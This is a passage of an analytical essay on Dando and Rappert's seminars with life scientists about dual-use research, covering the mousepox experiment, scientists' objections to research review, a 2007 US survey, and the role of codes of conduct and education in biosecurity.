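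The challenges also pointed towards Rappert's own opinions. When he answered "science is inevitable" by asking about funding, he was making part of his case against judging findings one at a time. The briefing paper by Dando and Rappert lists inevitability among the objections that are "relatively easy to dismiss".

Rappert and colleagues acknowledge how much the moderators controlled the discussions. The moderators chose who spoke and when to move on, partly to stop the best-informed people from dominating. They saved their own views for a general statement at the end, if there was time, so relevant points that no participant raised often went unmentioned. They never settled when to correct factual mistakes, because too many corrections would have turned the discussion into a lecture.

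Participants rarely challenged the information on the slides, even in later American seminars where several people usually knew the subject. At least one slide deserved a challenge, because Dando and Rappert had heard its story about earlier, quietly published results secondhand and could not check it, though papers from before 2001 did show that such a result was possible. Woolgar and Pawluch's objection applies here as much as to Chapter 1, since the moderators questioned everyone's assumptions while their own facts mostly went unexamined.

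South African audiences were more suspicious than British ones. In five of the seven South African seminars, participants asked or made assertions about the aims of the moderators and the local organiser, which had happened only twice in all the British sessions. In three of those five, participants treated the visitors more or less as agents of an American preoccupation with bioterrorism. Rappert and colleagues admit they had no good way to explore this charge, which often shut down discussion, as "inevitability" had.

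### Did the seminars record views or create them?

Few participants had heard of the mousepox experiment, so many must have formed their opinions of it during the discussion. Dando and Rappert acknowledge this. They wanted to encourage deliberation more than to collect "pre-established positions". They also say that they could not report any one person's answers to all six of their questions. Yet they describe the prevailing opinion among the scientists they met and predict that other audiences would respond the same way.

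The transcripts are probably best read as a record of the arguments life scientists make in front of their colleagues when someone first raises dual use. That is narrower than a record of what scientists think, but it is useful for policy. As Rappert and colleagues point out, university departments would have to carry out any new biosecurity measures, and they make decisions in groups where some people are more senior or assertive than others.

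Seminars in other countries offered a partial check. By August 2006 the researchers had held four in the Netherlands, seven in South Africa, twelve in the United States and two in Finland. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, later put the number of seminars at ninety. The same broad approach worked in every country and the responses were mostly alike, although South African institutions differed sharply from one another. The researchers had expected to rewrite their questions for each country. They had thought Dutch scientists would be more open to oversight than British ones, Americans would worry more about bioterrorism, and South Africans would be more doubtful about spending money on dual use or regulating it.

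Life scientists in different countries may think alike, or the same moderators using similar slides may get a similar conversation wherever they go. The first-year students are the best evidence against the second explanation, because they ended up on the other side of the argument after a seminar of the same design, but they were a single audience. Seminars run by other moderators, or a few written questions before and after each session, would have been a better test.

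### Advice from a doubter

Despite this doubt, Dando and Rappert gave advice in their briefing paper for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who were about to discuss codes of conduct for scientists. They called for an urgent effort to raise awareness and suggested adding dual use to the standard curriculum for life scientists. They also thought a country like Britain could run a reasonably transparent national review system, if people decided one was needed and feasible.

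These recommendations assume that the danger is serious enough to be worth scientists' time. The briefing paper contains little argument for this beyond the concern of governments and security specialists. By the standard Rappert set in Chapter 1 two years later, the assumption needed a justification. The teaching proposal depends on it least, because someone who doubts the threat could still think that biologists should know about the convention. The convention's members had agreed in 1996 that it was important to cover it in textbooks and scientific courses.

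Rappert later tried to be useful to policymakers without settling their disputes. In *The Definitions, Uses, and Implications of Biosecurity*, Rappert (2009) looks at what people use the word "biosecurity" to do and declines to define it. At a forum in Budapest in 2008, somebody proposed an international working group to clarify the word's meaning. The participants rejected the idea and agreed to avoid the word, although the forum's final report went on using it. Rappert heard there that the proposal was as much about giving newcomers, particularly from outside the West, a place to voice their concerns as about clarifying the word. An organiser who knew this could have given them such a place without asking anybody to agree on a definition.

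Understanding a disagreement in this way does not settle how to divide a budget. Rappert mentions the question of how much an East African country with endemic disease and too little money for basic healthcare should worry about biological weapons. He calls this "the very stuff of politics" and says no more about it.

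## What did life scientists say about limits on their work?

Most of the scientists at the British seminars had never heard of the mousepox experiment, although specialists in biological weapons had been arguing about it since 2001. This surprised Dando and Rappert, who began asking audiences how many people knew of it. They write that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% to have heard of it, or about two people in a typical audience of 25.

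Participants almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, and those who did rarely understood it. They hardly ever brought up the weapons programmes that states ran in the twentieth century, or the security reviews that many leading journals had already introduced. Nobody clearly explained how life-science research might contribute to a weapon, even to argue that it wouldn't. Participants did care about the social effects of science, and one called value-free science a myth.

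### Two imaginary scientists

Dando and Rappert described two "ideal types" to make sense of what they heard. The sociologist Max Weber used this term for a deliberately one-sided model that helps a researcher compare messy real cases. The word "ideal" does not mean that the type is desirable.

A "security conscious" scientist thinks biological weapons are a serious problem that life-science research could make worse. This scientist believes security reviews of projects and papers, with national and international systems to oversee them, should be introduced and could work. A "classic open science" scientist sees little evidence of a threat, or of research adding to it, and thinks these reviews are neither desirable nor workable.

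Dando and Rappert concluded that the classic view predominated. They looked at which arguments came up rather than sorting individuals into types, because few participants had a consistent set of opinions. A few people worried that publications could give terrorists a "roadmap", and two participants in an early seminar thought it reasonable for someone to have an overview of what research was for. Far more people argued against controls. On the threat, participants said that terrorists could use cheap, simple methods, or that unregulated laboratories abroad were a bigger worry than universities.

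This conclusion is probably right, but readers can't check all of it. Dando and Rappert counted the objections to controls but published no count of the arguments in favour.

### The objections

The counts come from 15 of the 25 seminars and show how often different people made versions of the same argument.

| Proposal | Heard more than ten times | Heard five to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-project review | Someone will do the experiment anyway | Only an experiment proves that something works; it alerts people to a danger; it helps in designing countermeasures |
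| Pre-publication review | The results will get out anyway; scientists are under pressure to publish | Publication alerts people to a danger; it helps in designing countermeasures; scientists have a duty to publish; the work is hard to repeat, so the danger is small; censorship harms science |
| National review system | Nobody can judge the dangers objectively; review will hold back harmless research; people will evade it at home or abroad; British life science is already overregulated | Someone could abuse the system |

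These numbers are a weak guide to what life scientists think. An argument that came up eleven times in 15 seminars averaged less than one mention per seminar. Participants also heard one another, so an early speaker may have prompted others to agree or left them with no reason to repeat the point. All but one of the 25 universities were British, and the seminars provide little evidence about scientists in industry or government laboratories.

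Pressure to publish is an odd item in the table because it explains why scientists would resist restrictions even if they had doubts, but gives no reason to think that publication is safe. One participant guessed that the mousepox researchers probably knew they should "sit on it", but had put in too much work not to publish. In another seminar, a moderator suggested that the rule was now "publicise or perish", and the audience agreed in chorus. Many scientists disliked this pressure but thought their funding depended on giving in to it.

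### Would someone else do it anyway?

The main argument against pre-project review was that the research was inevitable. One participant said that if Wimmer had not synthesised poliovirus, someone else would have. Another compared stopping such work to stopping the sun from rising.

This is plausible for poliovirus, since the techniques already existed. But it shows only that somebody would have done the experiment eventually, and a delay of a few years could still be useful if researchers spent it developing a vaccine or drug. The argument also weakens the scientists' own case for doing the work, because if another laboratory would soon have made the virus, governments would soon have been warned without Wimmer's experiment.

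It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that review would hold back harmless research, since rules strong enough to stop harmless experiments could presumably stop some dangerous ones. The best version of the argument is that strict British rules would just move the work abroad, so Britain would lose the research and nobody would be safer. One participant did predict that scientists would "decamp and go elsewhere". This is a good objection to one country acting alone, but countries could answer it by agreeing on common rules. Dando and Rappert had wanted to discuss an international system, but participants knew so little about the convention that there was no time to raise it directly.

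### Is knowledge "out" once someone has published it?

The moderators had already noticed that two claims conflicted, one that results would spread whatever journals did and the other that published experiments were too hard to repeat to be dangerous.

In 2014 Rappert argued that people who think of knowledge as simply "out" treat it as a set of written statements, but that using a finding also takes practical skill. He concluded that there is some scope to slow the spread of weapons capabilities, and even to reverse it over time. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, make a similar point about "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people pick up by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. They cite research on how the need for this know-how, and for different teams of experts to work together at each stage, held back weapons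 programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq.

The two claims from the seminars are compatible, because in both, knowledge spreads mainly through people. One participant said that results would spread without publication because researchers typically spend two or three years in a laboratory and then take their expertise elsewhere. Another said that anyone trying to repeat a difficult experiment ends up contacting the original laboratory for help. If they are right, cutting the methods from a paper would achieve less than supporters of pre-publication review hope, and decisions about whom to train or work with would matter more.

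Skill may become less of a barrier. Some supporters of synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, say the field will reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Marris and colleagues doubt it will be that simple. They also found that the same kinds of people ignored tacit knowledge in some settings and appealed to it in others, as suited their goals.

### The objections that were harder to answer

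Dando and Rappert thought they could answer the claims about inevitability and disclosure. They also thought that careful rules need not hold back harmless research. They took four other concerns more seriously: pressure to publish, overregulation, evasion, and the difficulty of judging dangers objectively.

Pre-project review is meant to stop honest scientists from producing something that a terrorist could copy, so it can be useful even if terrorists evade it. This weakens one participant's objection that only people who posed no threat would submit their proposals, while a terrorist could work in a garden shed. Another participant predicted that honest scientists would decide the rules did not apply to them. This is a stronger objection, and it is a problem for any system that starts with researchers assessing their own work.

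The objection about judgement is the strongest. Participants said that scientists could not agree on what to regulate, and that a local committee reviewing research at the planning stage could not foresee how people might apply it. Rappert says much the same about risk–benefit review, but he concluded that reviewers should look at whole lines of research. Many participants concluded that there should be no review. That doesn't follow, because letting all research go ahead also depends on a judgement about the consequences.

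Dando and Rappert mention a system from a University of Maryland project that might make the task easier. Researchers would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and their answers would place each proposal in one of three levels of danger. Local reviewers would handle the lowest level, which would contain most research, and national or international bodies would handle the rest. Social harms and benefits would be weighed only after that. This would leave fewer hard cases, but Dando and Rappert acknowledge that someone would still have to be able to weigh the harms and benefits credibly.

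### What American scientists said in 2007

The 2007 survey of American scientists that Rappert cited suggests that scientists may be more worried than the British seminars implied. He wrote that nearly one in six had changed their research. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports that 260 of 1,744 respondents had done so, which is 15%, or closer to one in seven.

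Some respondents had dropped projects, ended collaborations or kept results to themselves. Much of this happened before publication, so a journal's security review would never detect it. These decisions may not all have been sensible. A few respondents described foreigners as possible security risks, and the committee that analysed the survey worried that some scientists were overreacting.

Some evidence suggests that the few who replied were not typical. A quarter of them said they had worked with select agents, while the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of the same publication, estimates that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. The question also covered past work, which may explain some of the gap. If nobody who failed to reply had changed anything, the 260 would be only 2.6% of the 10,000 scientists approached.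 Even that would be noticeable self-restraint in a field where formal reviewers hardly ever flagged anything.

The respondents' opinions do not fit either of Dando and Rappert's types. On average, they put the chance of a bioterrorist attack somewhere in the world within five years at 51%, and the chance of an attack aided by dual-use research at 28%. Yet only 26% wanted more federal oversight, and 21% supported restrictions on publishing findings because of their dual-use potential. Far more supported measures that scientists would run themselves. For example, 82% thought professional societies should have codes of conduct covering dual-use research, and 87% thought lead researchers should make the first assessment of their own work.

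So scientists can take the threat seriously and still reject most controls. This may have been true of some of the British participants, but the moderators never asked them directly how serious they thought the threat was.

Scientists may also be willing to assess their own work but not able to. In the survey, 82 people said that their current research fell into one of the seven categories that the US advisory board then thought might need special review, but 30 percent of them did not consider their research dual use. They may have had good reasons, since not every experiment in those categories is dangerous, but a system that relied on them to report their own work could miss it.

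### Could a code of conduct help?

Governments were interested in codes partly because they had failed to agree on anything stronger. In 2001 the United States rejected a legally binding agreement to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and that November President Bush proposed several measures, including a code of ethics for bioscientists. The idea was already decades old; Rappert and Dando's undated slides, *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*, quote a 1968 *New Scientist* editorial headed "Wanted – A Code of Conduct".

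A month before the seminars began, Rappert (2004) examined what a code for life scientists could do in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*. He distinguished codes of ethics, which set out ideals, from codes of conduct, which advise people and encourage them to think, and codes of practice, which are enforced.

He had doubts about all of them. A code of ethics can be too vague to guide anyone. In 1985 the American Society for Microbiology told its members to discourage uses of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind", but did not say which uses those were. Its members had long disagreed about this. In 1970 the society's president had defended continuing research on biological weapons, partly because it might help prevent disease. Codes can also contradict themselves. The Australian Society for Microbiology barred its members from knowingly doing research to produce biological warfare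 agents, but also told them to protect the community from microbiological hazards. Both supporters and opponents of a disputed biodefence project could have cited that code.

Codes of practice have more force, but they add little if they only repeat existing law. Rappert also warned that professions sometimes adopt codes to avoid stricter rules. The American Society for Microbiology had said openly that it preferred a self-imposed code to a mandatory system.

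Rappert still saw some value in codes, mainly in the process of writing them. He quoted the saying "a code is nothing, coding is everything", meaning that people learn by arguing about what the code should contain. He suggested using several kinds of code together, and drafted a code of conduct himself to provoke discussion.

### Education first

After the seminars, Dando and Rappert called education an "essential prerequisite" for developing codes. They reasoned that a code would work better if practising scientists helped to write it, and that scientists could not help much with a problem they had never heard of.

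This is a good reason not to hand people a finished code. It is a weaker reason to wait until everyone has taken a course, because Rappert argued earlier that writing a code is itself a form of education. Dando and Rappert seem to accept this, since they end by saying that a code could contribute to further engagement with scientists. But somebody has to start the process, and their slides describe a stalemate in which governments expected scientists to lead on research conduct, while scientists expected governments to lead on security.

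The Swiss national academy of sciences started work on a code of conduct, but the plan became an education project. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, describe discussions with 46 scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. People who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, said they regularly thought about misuse. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere, and graduate students said their courses had not covered the subject. Most participants doubted a code would be useful. Many disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes, while others wanted more specific rules. But nearly all supported education and open discussion, so the academy published a brochure instead.

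These were structured discussions with a small group, so they share some of the weaknesses of the British seminars. But they suggest that Dando and Rappert's audiences were not unusual, and that awareness depends heavily on what a scientist works on. An average for all life scientists could hide the fact that those doing the most worrying experiments already know about the problem.

The convention's members later endorsed both approaches. At their Eighth Review Conference, they recognised the value of training, awareness-raising and voluntary codes, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021), which Dando co-wrote. Universities and other organisations also produced teaching materials. For example, Simon Whitby of the University of Bradford developed an online master's-level course to train future teachers of the subject, according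 to *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013). Less is known about whether such teaching works. In 2009 the National Research Council was still recommending research into the effectiveness of existing programmes.

Rappert raised a different worry in 2014. Educational material, like formal reviews, tends to focus on individual experiments, and he included his own seminars with Dando as an example. A student who learns about dual use from the mousepox paper may look out for similar papers and miss a danger that builds up over many ordinary ones. Dando and Rappert already thought in 2005 that discussing mousepox in isolation might miss the point, because similar experiments could follow on rabbitpox, cowpox and monkeypox, and eventually on smallpox. A course could ask students at what stage they would have stopped funding that work.

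Education also does not remove the pressure to publish. A few of the Swiss participants thought it would not be enough, because competition discourages scientists from volunteering information about risks. They suggested that funders could offer extra money to projects whose researchers study how their own work could be misused.
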